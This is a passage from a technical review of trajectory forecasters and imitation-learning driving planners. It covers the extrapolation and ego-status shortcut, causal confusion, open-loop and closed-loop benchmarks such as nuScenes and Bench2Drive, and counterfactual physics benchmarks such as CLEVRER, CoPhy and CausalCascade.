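Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed recent retest in *Super Agents and Confounders*. They computed Shapley values for individual road users in five forecasters, measuring accuracy by the probability given to the true path. They compared forecasts made with all the road users, with none, and with only those that helped according to their Shapley values. The table gives minADE in metres, with the change from the first column. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because the datasets use different scoring rules. BeTop predicts two vehicles together, and its figures without other road users still include both.

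| Forecaster | Recordings | All road users | None | Only those that helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.053 | 1.116 (+6%) | 0.961 (−9%) |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 0.948 | 1.024 (+8%) | 0.882 (−7%) |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 | 0.893 (+28%) | 0.695 (−1%) |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 | 0.841 (+25%) | 0.667 (−1%) |
| BeTop | Waymo | 0.988 | 1.221 (+24%) | 0.912 (−8%) |

Jost and colleagues conclude that the helpful and harmful road users nearly cancel out, which fairly describes the nuScenes models but not MTR and EDA. On nuScenes, the harmful road users undid about half of the benefit from the helpful ones. MTR and EDA became much less accurate without other road users and gained almost nothing when only the harmful ones were removed. None of the five models simply extrapolates, although the accuracy of the two nuScenes models is fairly close to that of extrapolation.

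The last column also needs caution because Jost and colleagues used the true outcome to identify which road users helped. Even if a forecaster shifted its output at random for each neighbour, keeping only the shifts that went the right way would lower its error. QEANet's responses do seem partly random in this sense. Jost and colleagues trained it five times from different random starting points, and the five versions agreed on which road users helped hardly more often than expected by chance. A single trained version was consistent from one run to the next, so the disagreement arose in training.

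Jost and colleagues also compared MTR's Shapley values with the human labels from Roelofs and colleagues. Relevant road users were only slightly more likely than chance to improve the forecast, and irrelevant ones matched chance. The deletion results suggest that MTR does prioritise the relevant ones, although Jost and colleagues conclude from the Shapley comparison that it doesn't. Deleting the relevant road users changed MTR's error by 62% on average, compared with 13% for the irrelevant ones. For EDA, the figures were 73% and 17%. The Shapley comparison counts only whether a road user helps or harms the forecast, whereas the deletions also reflect how much. Relevant road users evidently influence these forecasts far more, though they don't always improve them.

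In the models Roelofs and colleagues tested, deleting all the irrelevant road users had nearly as large an effect as deleting the relevant ones. It isn't clear why MTR and EDA distinguish the two groups so much better. A newer architecture probably doesn't explain MTR's result, because MTR dates from 2022, the same year as the benchmark.

Filtering the information from other road users makes forecasts less sensitive to irrelevant ones. *Curb Your Attention* (2024) restricts a network's attention to the road users it infers are relevant, and reports up to 54% better robustness to deletions with little loss of accuracy. Jost and colleagues added a penalty on how much information passes from the neighbours to the forecast. For MTR, the penalty reduced the change caused by deleting irrelevant road users from 12.7% to 11.6% and slightly improved accuracy, but separately trained versions still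 disagreed about which neighbours helped the forecast.

For the August 2026 benchmark *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) set aside the 15% of Waymo scenes with the most irrelevant road users, hid those road users and tested four forecasters trained on the other scenes. Their minADE was 23–35% higher than on ordinary validation scenes. This compares two different sets of scenes, so it is a different quantity from the 25–38% that Roelofs and colleagues report. The increase may mean that irrelevant road users remain a serious problem, or the crowded scenes may be harder. A baseline that receives only the target's own past, and so can't react to hidden road users, also did 6% worse on them. Testing the same crowded scenes with nobody hidden would separate the two causes.

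The baseline in that study had a minADE of 3.6 m on ordinary scenes, four times that of the best forecaster, Wayformer. Ignoring neighbours can't explain the whole difference, because the baseline also lacks a map and is a much smaller network. The losses that Jost and colleagues measured probably overestimate how much neighbours improve forecasts, because the team didn't retrain the models without neighbours.

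Basketball forecasters and several Waymo models clearly depend on neighbours, so it is no longer accurate to say that motion forecasters in general ignore them. On the older pedestrian recordings, using neighbours improves forecasts only slightly, and extrapolation remains a strong strategy. Even networks that respond to neighbours may not learn the right response from data alone. *Studying the Effect of Explicit Interaction Representations on Learning Scene-level Distributions* (2025) found that letting a network work out interactions for itself is often not enough for good forecasts. The accuracy of these responses in real traffic is still largely unknown, because the best measurements of neighbours' true effects come from simulated crowds, whose members follow much simpler rules than people do.

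## Driving planners that continue the car's own past motion

A self-driving car has to forecast the motion of other road users and plan its own path. Many developers produce that path with a *planner*, a network trained to imitate human drivers. They record people driving, give the network the car's sensor data up to some moment, and train it to output what the driver did next. Formally, this is the same task as forecasting any other vehicle, with the car's own past motion as H and everything around it as S.

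H comes from a different source in the recordings than when the planner drives. In the recordings, a competent driver produced the car's past motion, so H contains a lot of indirect information about the surroundings. If the car has been slowing for the last second, there is usually a stop sign or a queue ahead, because the driver saw it and braked. When the planner drives, its own earlier outputs produce the past motion. If it has ignored a stop sign so far, the car hasn't slowed, and H contains no hint of the sign. P(S | H), how often each kind of surroundings accompanies a given past motion, is therefore different when the planner drives, even though the physics and the traffic rules are the same.

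### How a stopped car stays stopped

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a minimal case in which the planner only chooses between braking and accelerating. A driver waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. Suppose the recording has ten frames per second, with 20 seconds of waiting and 10 seconds of driving. A planner that always repeats the previous action is wrong on one frame in 300, the one where the driver first presses the accelerator.

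In *open-loop evaluation*, which scores predictions against a recording, this planner is 99.7% accurate. One frame after its mistake, the input shows that the driver has accelerated, so repeating the last action is right again.

In *closed-loop evaluation*, the planner's outputs determine what happens next. Suppose the car is stopped at a red light. When the light turns green, a planner that continues the car's past motion still outputs "brake". The car doesn't move, so a tenth of a second later the input again shows a braking car, and the planner brakes again. The car never leaves because the planner's output doesn't depend on the light.

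Real planners rarely rely on past motion alone, but a weaker form of this shortcut is common. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) calls it the "inertia problem". In the training data, a stopped car nearly always stays stopped for the next moment, so planners learn to link low speed with not accelerating. They then stop too often and have trouble restarting. One remedy is to train the network to also predict the car's speed from the camera image, so that it has to learn from the scene how fast the car should be going.

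### Early evidence from imitation learning

Waymo's *ChauffeurNet*, the source of the stop-sign example near the start, is an early attempt at a fix. The network receives top-down drawings of the scene, one of which shows the car's positions over the previous eight seconds as a trail of dots. The developers used *past-motion dropout*, erasing all of the trail except the current position in half of the training examples, so that the network had to predict the driver's actions from other information.

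In simulation, the final model behaved correctly in all 20 scenes tested with and without a stop sign, and in all 20 tested with and without other vehicles, with everything else kept the same. This is good evidence against extrapolation in the final model but weak evidence that dropout prevented it, because every version compared used dropout. The version trained with dropout and plain imitation hit a parked car in about half of the trials, and it never recovered when it started out of position in its lane. The final model, which was also trained on artificially disturbed paths with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, recovered every time. On 10,000 recorded examples, however, the plain imitation version had the lower open-loop error.

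de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, gave the general problem its name. Their example is a planner that can see the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The planner learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recordings very well and is useless on the road. Unlike a rolling ball's velocity, the brake light merely accompanies what happens next, as does the driver's previous action. The cause is the pedestrian in front.

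The strongest driving evidence in the paper comes from an earlier experiment in the video game GTA V, which compared two planners with the same architecture, only one of which received the car's past positions. That planner predicted held-out driving better than the other (0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better) but drove worse. It covered 145 units of distance against 269, needed 2.9 interventions against 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4, although the collision counts varied a lot. De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect deliberately by printing the previous action on the screen of Atari games. In Pong, the imitator that could see the previous action predicted the expert's moves better but played worse.

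Wen and colleagues traced the problem more specifically to copying the previous action. They expect an imitator network to do this when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the network can easily infer the previous action from its input. To test for copying, they trained a separate small network to predict each action from the nine before it. On all six simulated robots, the imitator's actions were easier to predict this way than the expert's. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the prediction error was about one-eighth as large for the imitator as for the expert. On another robot, some imitators never started moving.

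One remedy trains a second network to recover the previous action from the imitator's internal representation, and trains the imitator to prevent this. The second network also receives the correct next action, so the imitator is not trained to discard information that the two actions share. On Hopper, this raised the imitator's error in predicting the expert's actions about tenfold but more than doubled its reward, from 293 to 683. Also limiting the information in the representation raised the reward to 1,086, compared with the expert's 1,780. The method did not significantly improve results in experiments with images, the case that matters most for driving.

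In their experiments, history could help more than it hurt: on five of the six robots, imitators that received two successive observations did better than those that received one. Hiding the earlier observations at random, as ChauffeurNet does with past motion, gave lower rewards than ordinary imitation on five of the six. ChauffeurNet receives past motion as a separate input, so developers can erase it without erasing anything else, but the robots' earlier observations also reveal how fast each joint is moving, which the imitator needs.

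Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some reject causal confusion as an explanation and blame the shift in inputs that feedback creates. In the traffic-light example, the harm comes mostly from the two together, because the planner copies the car's past motion instead of watching the light, and that motion comes from its own driving rather than a human's. The same paper treats all these failures as unsolved, since each has needed its own fix and nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another.

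### Ego status on nuScenes

Around 2023, many researchers were comparing planners by their open-loop error on nuScenes, the driving recordings mentioned earlier. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) showed that this error is a poor way to compare planners. They found that 73.9% of the data is straight driving. They then trained Ego-MLP, a small network without camera input. It receives only the *ego status* (the car's own measured motion, such as velocity and acceleration) and a driving command such as "turn left".

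The table compares it with UniAD and VAD, two well-known camera-based planners. The error is the average distance between the planned position and the driver's true position one, two and three seconds ahead.

| Planner | Average error | Planned paths that hit a road user | Planned paths that cross a road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
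| VAD with ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD with ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD without ego status | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD without ego status | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

VAD has a skill of 55% against the go-straight baseline but −6% against Ego-MLP. This is the problem with weak baselines described earlier, although Ego-MLP isn't a pure extrapolator, because its input includes a command that indicates upcoming turns.

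The planners rank differently when judged by how often their paths cross road edges. Ego-MLP's paths do so nearly twice as often as UniAD's, so UniAD does benefit from its cameras in a way that the average error doesn't reflect. Li and colleagues found the same when they added map recognition to their own simple camera planner. Its average error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 m, but its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. Turns make up only about 13% of the evaluation scenes, so they have little effect on the average.

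They also altered the inputs of the version of VAD that receives ego status.

| Change to the input | Average error | Planned paths that hit a road user | Planned paths that cross a road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed multiplied by 1.5 | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |

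With blank images VAD detects nothing at all, yet its average error grows by only 9 cm. Li and colleagues call the damage to planning minor. That is fair for the average error but not for safety, because collisions rose by about 64% and road-edge crossings by 50%. VAD was using its cameras a little, in the few scenes where they mattered. (The low road-edge figure at zero speed is an artefact, since a path that goes nowhere rarely crosses anything.)

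In the speed tests, the plan closely follows the speed given to the planner. Halving that speed causes about half as much error as setting it to zero, as would happen if the planned distance were proportional to the speed given. When Li and colleagues set the speed to 100 m/s, VAD's errors after one, two and three seconds were 113, 206 and 306 m, roughly what continuing at 100 m/s would produce.

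Ego status also changed what a camera planner learned. When Li and colleagues added it to their own planner, training was much faster, but the planner's internal map of the surroundings was then active mostly right around the car, and often behind it, instead of on the road ahead.

### Why a planner still needs its own speed

Planners should still know how fast the car is going, because speed determines which paths are possible. With braking of 5 m/s², a car at 5 m/s stops in 2.5 m, while a car at 15 m/s needs 22.5 m. If an obstacle appears 15 m ahead, the slower car can stop in time and the faster one has to swerve, but a single photograph could look identical in both cases. The planner should then use the scene to choose among the possible paths.

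The altered-speed tests are weaker evidence than they seem that a planner ignores the scene, because a planner that used the scene perfectly and relied on its speedometer would also go wrong when given a false speed. Blanking the cameras is more informative, and changing one relevant thing in the scene while keeping the speed fixed is better still.

Removing ego status does not fully solve the problem either. Without it, UniAD's and VAD's errors and collision rates more than doubled. A planner that receives several past camera frames can also infer the car's speed from them, so the shortcut may remain. The benchmark is still a poor one, too. When neither planner received ego status, Li and colleagues' simple planner, which also had no map, had about half of UniAD's error (0.55 against 1.03 m), but its paths crossed road edges more than twice as often.

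### Newer benchmarks

Planners without cameras have done badly in closed-loop tests. The most common of these tests, Bench2Drive, has 220 simulated routes of about 150 m, each with one dangerous situation. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) defines the benchmark's driving score as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light. A planner that completes a route but commits both offences scores 42.

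AD-MLP, the predecessor of Ego-MLP, receives the car's past path as well as its ego status. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that AD-MLP has a driving score of 18 on Bench2Drive and completes none of the routes successfully. The paper's own planner scores 87 and succeeds on 72% of them.

AD-MLP also does badly in *open-loop* tests on the newer data. *ReAL-AD* (2025) reports an error of 3.39 m for it on Bench2Drive, against 0.84 m for a planner with cameras. On *DriveE2E* (2025), which recreates real traffic in a simulator, its error is 8.36 m, against 0.89 m for VAD and 1.08 m for UniAD. It also succeeds on only 1% of closed-loop routes there, against UniAD's 47%. So the problem with nuScenes was at least partly its easy scenes, not only the open-loop method. The 8.36 m error is suspiciously large, though.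 Over horizons of one and two seconds, it amounts to misjudging the speed by about 5.6 m/s, and a decent extrapolator should do better.

*NAVSIM* (2024) uses real recordings. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), it selects scenes where the future plan can't be extrapolated from the car's history. A simulator then drives the planned path for four seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded motion. This setup removes most of the reward for extrapolating. It doesn't test the feedback loop, because the planner plans only once per scene and never receives the results of its own driving as input.

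On the newer data, open-loop error predicts closed-loop driving only loosely. In a Bench2Drive comparison in *MAPLE* (2026), three planners had errors of 1.70 m, 0.95 m and 0.69 m, and driving scores of 59.9, 62.4 and 86.8, respectively. Lower error went with better driving, but the score rose by only 2.5 points between the first two planners, whose errors differed by 0.75 m, and by 24.4 points between the second and third, whose errors differed by 0.26 m. The planners also differed in their navigation inputs and controllers.

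Closed-loop scores can also be misleading. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) tested a blind baseline on ten Bench2Drive routes. The baseline drives at a fixed 5 m/s and steers toward the next route point supplied by the benchmark. It scored 48.6, compared with 53.4 for UniAD and 52.4 for VAD. It succeeded on two routes, while UniAD and VAD each succeeded on three.

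This is consistent with the AD-MLP result because the two blind planners fail differently. AD-MLP has to choose its speed from its own past speed, so it can get stuck, whereas a car that always drives at 5 m/s keeps moving and doesn't have to work out its own steering. UniAD didn't do all of its own steering either, because the benchmark's default controller often replaced a planner's steering with an angle toward the route point. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched this off, UniAD's score fell to 19.8, while VAD's barely changed. They remark that UniAD perceives and predicts well but its planning component makes little use of the results, which fits the nuScenes findings.

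Across all 220 routes, with this and another fault corrected, cars driven by UniAD and VAD were stationary for 46% and 48% of the time. This is consistent with the inertia problem, although a car can also be stuck behind an obstacle or against a kerb. Planners that spent more time stationary also tended to get higher comfort scores on the benchmark, with a correlation of 0.97 across eight planners.

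TFv6, a more recent planner than UniAD and VAD, scored 94.5 in the same tests and succeeded on 86% of the routes. Each route contains a dangerous situation, so it's hard to see how a planner could do this by continuing the car's past motion. However, the routes are short, and planners often train in the simulated towns where they are tested.

### Restricting where past motion enters

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, attribute the shortcut to the architecture. In planners such as VAD, the network receives ego status early, while it is still forming a representation of the surroundings. Their planner, AdaptiveAD, has one branch that forms this representation without ego status and another that receives ego status, and it combines the two branches' plans at the end. They repeated the altered-speed tests on three benchmarks.

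| Test | VAD, true speed | VAD, speed set to zero | AdaptiveAD, true speed | AdaptiveAD, speed set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes error (lower is better) | 0.61 m | 5.54 m | 0.47 m | 4.08 m |
| NAVSIM score | 81.2 | 51.5 | 86.4 | 61.4 |
| Bench2Drive driving score | 44.4 | 14.6 | 49.5 | 19.9 |

AdaptiveAD is better in every column, but Tang and colleagues overstate its independence from ego status. When the speed input is set to zero, its nuScenes error rises to nearly nine times its normal value, compared with nine times for VAD. On Bench2Drive, its score falls by 60%, compared with 67% for VAD. The separation between its two branches is also incomplete, because the scene branch is trained to match features from the branch that receives the speed. Tang and colleagues argue that little information leaks this way.

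Gagvani and colleagues studied a planner that limits its use of past motion more strictly and whose internal features depend partly on the camera image. The network uses the car's history and route only to set the starting value of one vector, then adds visual information to that vector before proposing any paths. On Waymo recordings of rare situations, the planner's average error was 1.40 m, slightly lower than the 1.48–1.50 m of three other planners.

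Gagvani and colleagues also edited the camera image while keeping the car's past motion fixed. In one scene they turned a green light red, and the planned path changed from driving on to a full stop. In another they added a stop sign, and the path became shorter. A planner that only extrapolated past motion would have output the same path before and after each edit. But the evaluation was entirely open-loop. It's also unclear how much the restriction contributed, because there was no comparison with an otherwise identical planner that receives past motion in a different way.

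### Deleting the object a driving model names as its reason

Some recent planners are *vision-language-action models*, which write a short explanation, such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk", before they output a path. If the explanation is accurate, the pedestrian affects the path. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) gave an early reason to doubt that such explanations are accurate. According to *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026), planning in the 2025 paper's experiments could stay strong without any visual input but got worse without certain text inputs.

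Manalu and colleagues tested the explanations of three models (AutoVLA and two versions of Nvidia's Alpamayo) by deleting the object that a model named, while keeping the car's past motion the same. They did this for 425 objects. They located each object in every camera frame, checked the outlines by hand, and used an image editor that also removes shadows and reflections. Human raters gave the edits 4.6 out of 5 on average, which makes it less likely that a model is merely reacting to a strange picture.

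The new explanations never described the deleted object as still present, but the paths didn't always change to match the explanations. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original explanation was that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck deleted, the explanation changed to nudging left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues found such mismatches by inspecting the outputs, and don't report how common the mismatches were or how far the paths moved.

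These models do make some use of their cameras. Blanking the images moved the planned paths of the three models and a fourth, ORION, by 2.4–3.3 m on average. VAD's paths with and without images were at most 0.83 m apart on average, the sum of its average errors with images (0.37 m) and without (0.46 m). The comparison is rough because the models may plan over different lengths of time.

A path that stays the same after a deletion could therefore mean that the model is continuing the car's past motion, or that its path depends on the scene in ways the text doesn't describe. There is good evidence that the Alpamayo models' paths often don't match their text, even in unedited scenes. When Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would move left or right, its path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 cases. For the older version it was 59 of 121, so both were at about chance. AutoVLA's path matched its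 stated direction in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset. But when Manalu and colleagues rewrote its explanation to support a different decision, the path usually moved less than when they deleted the text.

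## Benchmarks that remove or alter an object

Manalu and colleagues could delete a truck from a recording, but they couldn't find out how the human driver would have driven without it. Several physical prediction benchmarks also remove or alter objects, and most use a simulator that can provide the true outcome. These benchmarks don't all test the same thing, because the question "what if this object weren't there?" has two possible meanings.

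### Interventions and counterfactuals

In the two-ball example, suppose that B always looks the same but weighs as much as A in half of the scenes and three times as much in the other half. If B starts half a metre ahead, then after one second A is at 0.5 m if the weights are equal and, having bounced back, at 0.25 m if B is heavier.

An *intervention question* is about a changed starting state. For example, where will A be after a second if someone places B only 0.2 m ahead? A will stop at 0.2 m if the two weigh the same, and bounce back to 0.2 m behind its starting point if B is heavier. B's weight is unknown, so the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of these two positions, 0 m.

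A *counterfactual question* is about one episode that has already happened. Suppose someone watched A hit B at 0.5 m and end up at 0.25 m, and is asked where A would have ended up if B had been 0.2 m ahead instead. The observed outcome shows that B was the heavy one, so the answer is 0.2 m behind the starting point. The reasoning takes three steps, usually called abduction (inferring the hidden facts from what happened), action (making the change) and prediction (predicting again with the hidden facts held fixed).

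Sometimes the two questions have the same answer. If someone removes B altogether, A travels a full metre whatever B weighed.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, found that developers of driving models often confuse the two. In one example, a recording shows a red car emerging from a side street, and the question is what the camera would have recorded if the driver had accelerated. The usual method gives a world model the new path and only the first part of the recording, before the red car appears, so the model can generate a plausible video without it. When Zhang and colleagues reran such episodes in a driving simulator, two world models used this way failed to match the true videos. The researchers got much closer, without retraining, by projecting what the rest of the recording showed into the new camera view and letting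 the model fill in the gaps. The other road users in these tests repeat the same motion whatever the driver does, so the tests don't measure whether a model can predict how road users affect one another.

### Why recordings alone can't answer counterfactual questions

*Counterfactual World Models* (November 2026) proves that training on what actually happened is not enough to answer counterfactual questions in general, no matter how much data there is or how good the model is. In its simplest example, a hidden disturbance U is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The outcome of one action is always U, while the outcome of the alternative is U in one possible world and 1 − U in another.

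In both worlds, each action's outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each recorded episode contains only one of the two actions, so recordings from the two worlds are statistically identical. But if the first action led to 0.9, the alternative would have led to 0.9 in one world and 0.1 in the other. The safest guess is 0.5, whatever outcome was observed.

An answer therefore requires some assumption about the physics. The paper assumes that the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, like a boat's engine and a current. Over a short time, changing the action then has nearly the same effect whatever the disturbance was, which gives the estimate

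counterfactual outcome ≈ observed outcome + forecast for the new action − forecast for the actual action

For example, suppose a model predicts that a boat will travel 10 m at full power and 6 m at reduced power. If the boat actually travelled 12 m at full power, it would have travelled about 12 + 6 − 10 = 8 m at reduced power. On four simulators, this correction raised the R² of counterfactual predictions from 38–46% to 86–96% without retraining.

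The paper lists sudden contacts as a case where the method can fail, as in the example of the two balls. With B half a metre ahead and its weight unknown, the best forecast puts A at 0.375 m, but A was actually at 0.25 m. Without B, the forecast is 1 m, which is exactly right, but the formula gives 0.25 + 1 − 0.375 = 0.875 m. B's weight affected A only through the collision, but the formula applies the same 0.125 m backward shift to a scene without one.

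Intervention questions are enough to detect the extrapolation shortcut, because a model that uses it will predict 1 m for A wherever B is. Results on counterfactual questions are harder to interpret, because a model that handles collisions well can still fail if its estimate of B's weight is wrong.

### CLEVRER

*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known set of questions about missing objects. It has about 20,000 short simulated videos of cubes, balls and cylinders colliding on a flat surface, and about 305,000 questions of four types. Hao (2020), in *A Hybrid AI Model Lets It Reason about the World's Physics*, gives an example of each:

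- Descriptive: what is the shape of the object that hits the cyan cylinder?
- Explanatory: what caused the grey cylinder and the cube to collide?
- Predictive: what will happen next?
- Counterfactual: if the grey object were missing, which event would not occur?

Descriptive questions have a one-word answer. For the other types, the model has to mark each option in a list as right or wrong. The per-option score is the share of options it marks correctly. The per-question score is the share of questions on which it marks every option correctly. With four options, flipping a coin for each one gives a per-option score of 50% and a per-question score of about 6%.

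In an invented counterfactual item, a green ball rolls into a grey ball at rest, the grey ball rolls into a yellow cube, and the yellow cube slides into a blue cylinder, all in one line. Elsewhere, a red ball hits a purple cube. The question is what would happen without the grey ball. If the objects weigh the same and there is little friction, the green ball would keep rolling and hit the yellow cube itself, and the cube would still slide into the cylinder.

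| Option | Correct answer | Answer if removal affects nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| The yellow cube hits the blue cylinder | Happens | Happens |
| The red ball hits the purple cube | Happens | Happens |
| The green ball hits the yellow cube | Happens | Doesn't happen |
| The green ball hits the purple cube | Doesn't happen | Doesn't happen |

The last column shows the answers of a model that deletes the grey ball's collisions and assumes that everything else stays the same. This model scores 75% per option on this item but 0% per question. The per-question score is more useful here because a model can get most options right without predicting any effect on the remaining objects.

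CLEVRER's objects have no hidden differences in mass or charge (a later benchmark, ComPhy, added those), so a model has little to infer about the objects themselves. It still needs the observed video, because some objects enter the scene partway through.

### Answering from a log of events

Rovai (2026), in *Deterministic Event-Graph Substrates as World Models for Counterfactual Reasoning*, showed that a program can answer many of these questions with almost no physics. The program has no learned parts. It takes a log of every entry, exit and collision from CLEVRER's annotations instead of processing the video.

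To determine whether a collision would still happen if an object were removed, the program works backwards from the collision. It finds every earlier event that involved either of the two colliding objects, then every event before those that involved any of the objects in them, and so on. If the removed object is in this history, the program's answer is that the collision would not happen.

In the invented item, the green ball hits the grey ball, which then hits the yellow cube. Both collisions are in the history of the cube's later collision with the blue cylinder, so if someone removes the green ball, the program predicts that the cube never reaches the cylinder. This is correct because nothing sets the grey ball rolling. The green ball is not in the history of the red ball's collision, so that collision still happens.

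If the grey ball is removed, the green ball hits the yellow cube. The log doesn't include this collision because the grey ball was in the way, so Rovai added a second rule: if two objects both collided with the removed object, they would collide with each other. This rule gives the right answer for the green ball and the yellow cube, but the program still gets the cylinder wrong because it doesn't compute the effects of the new collision. The second rule can also predict collisions that wouldn't happen. For example, if the grey ball had bounced between two objects at rest on opposite sides of the table, those two would never meet without it.

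Rovai gives three conditions under which the basic method is correct: the log contains every relevant event, events without the removed object in their history don't depend on it, and removal creates no new interactions. These conditions aren't quite sufficient. A ball that lightly brushes the green ball early on becomes part of the history of everything the green ball does later, even though the green ball might well have hit the same target without that contact.

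On CLEVRER's 9,333 counterfactual validation questions, the basic method scored 82.65% per option and 48.01% per question. Adding the rule for new collisions raised these to 86.69% and 59.85%. New collisions are therefore common enough to affect the scores substantially, and a simple rule captures many of them. Rovai also ran a standard physics engine forward from the annotations, with settings that didn't match the original simulation. It scored only 19.6% per question, well below the basic method, which uses no simulator.

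The predictive questions are even more relevant to extrapolation. For these, Rovai's program averages each object's velocity over the last five visible frames and extends its path in a straight line at that velocity. It predicts a collision whenever two objects would come close enough together. The program scored 69.5% per question, compared with about 25% for guessing. NS-DR, which Yi and colleagues introduced with the benchmark and which includes a learned predictor of motion, scored 68.7%. The comparison is rough because NS-DR had to work from the video and because Rovai's settings mattered a lot (an earlier version scored 52%).

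Constant velocity does well here because it is accurate until the first contact, and the question is usually which contact comes next. The program has to compare the objects' paths to find that contact, but it never has to predict how a collision changes an object's motion. A CLEVRER score is therefore evidence that a model has learned interactions only to the extent that it exceeds the scores of such simple rules. ALOE, a 2021 network that uses attention over learned representations of objects, exceeds those scores, with 87.5% on predictive questions and 75.6% on counterfactual ones. The same comparison is useful for Nam and colleagues' CLEVRER results, discussed later with their training method.

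### CoPhy and the value of copying

*CoPhy* (Baradel, Neverova and colleagues, 2019) requires models to predict positions instead of answering questions. In each test case, the model receives a starting frame and a six-second video of what followed. It then receives the same starting frame with an object moved or removed, and has to predict where every remaining object goes. The scenes contain block towers, bouncing balls, or moving objects that hit stationary ones.

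Each object has a mass of 1 or 10 and one of two levels of friction, and in the tower scenes the direction of gravity also varies. No single frame reveals these values. Baradel and colleagues chose scenes in which different hidden values lead to clearly different outcomes. They also selected the towers so that about half stay standing after the alteration. A model therefore has to infer the hidden values from the original video, which makes the test counterfactual.

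The table compares the mean squared errors of two networks with those of two baselines that involve no physics. One baseline copies the altered starting frame, as if nothing moved. The other copies the outcome of the original video, as if the alteration had no effect. Battaglia and colleagues' interaction network received only the altered start, while Baradel and colleagues' CoPhyNet also received the original video.

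| Scenes | Copy the altered start | Copy the original outcome | Interaction network | CoPhyNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towers of three blocks | 0.470 | 0.601 | 0.318 | 0.294 |
| Four bouncing balls | 6.538 | 2.688 | 4.785 | 1.978 |
| Collisions with stationary objects | 4.370 | 0.665 | 0.701 | 0.173 |

In the ball and collision scenes, copying the original outcome beat a network designed to model interactions. This doesn't show that the network ignored other objects, because it had only a single frame, which doesn't reveal the objects' masses or how fast a ball is moving. The original video contains information about both, so part of CoPhyNet's advantage may come simply from learning the balls' initial velocities.

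Copying the original outcome is the same as predicting that the change has no effect. Dividing CoPhyNet's error by the error of copying therefore gives a version of the ratio E described earlier, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no effect. This version uses the recorded outcome in place of the model's forecast for the unaltered scene. CoPhyNet's ratio is 0.26 for collisions, 0.49 for towers and 0.74 for bouncing balls. On the balls, its error was only about a quarter lower than the error from assuming that the change made no difference, a much weaker result than its 70% skill against the baseline in which nothing moves.

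People did worse at this task than a baseline that copies each block's starting position in the altered tower, so a model can beat them without predicting any motion. Baradel and colleagues asked 100 participants to click where each block would end up. The participants' average error was 59 pixels without the original video and 55 with it, compared with 33 for the copying baseline and 28 for CoPhyNet.

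### CausalCascade

In October 2026, Li and colleagues released CausalCascade, a benchmark that applies the same idea to modern video generators and is described in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*. It has 50 simulated scenes in which one event sets off a chain of others, as when a falling domino starts a cascade. They made 2,832 variants of these scenes by deleting, moving or resizing one object or changing its mass, and reran the simulator for each.

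The researchers tested nine openly available video generators on 225 pairs of scenes, each an original and one variant. Of the variants, 50 deleted an object, 50 moved one, 50 changed its size and 75 changed its mass. The generators received the first frame and a text description of the scene that didn't mention any future event. A change of mass is invisible, so only the text differed in those pairs.

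Two scores measure how the generated videos change between the original and the variant. Suppose a scene has two separate rows of dominoes, and someone deletes a domino from the middle of one row. The dominoes beyond the gap should stay standing, and the other row should fall as before. *Effect* measures whether motion stops or starts where it should, and *Preserve* measures whether the motion common to both true videos remains. A generator that ignored the deletion could score well on Preserve but would fail on Effect, while one that changed everything could do the reverse.

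Both scores compare regions of the picture where something moves. They divide the area where the generated and true regions overlap by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. All nine generators had low Effect scores for all four kinds of change, and their Preserve scores were also poor, at no more than about 0.25–0.30. Li and colleagues watched the videos and found some pairs that were nearly identical despite an important change and others that differed in the wrong way.

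The nearly identical pairs look like what a model would produce if it ignored other objects, but this interpretation is uncertain because the generators were already inaccurate on the unaltered scenes. On those scenes, the same kind of overlap averaged 0.194, or 0.043 when the motion also had to occur at the right time. A generator that puts the original motion in the wrong place will probably get a low Preserve score however well it responds to a deletion, though the ratio E is less sensitive to this problem.

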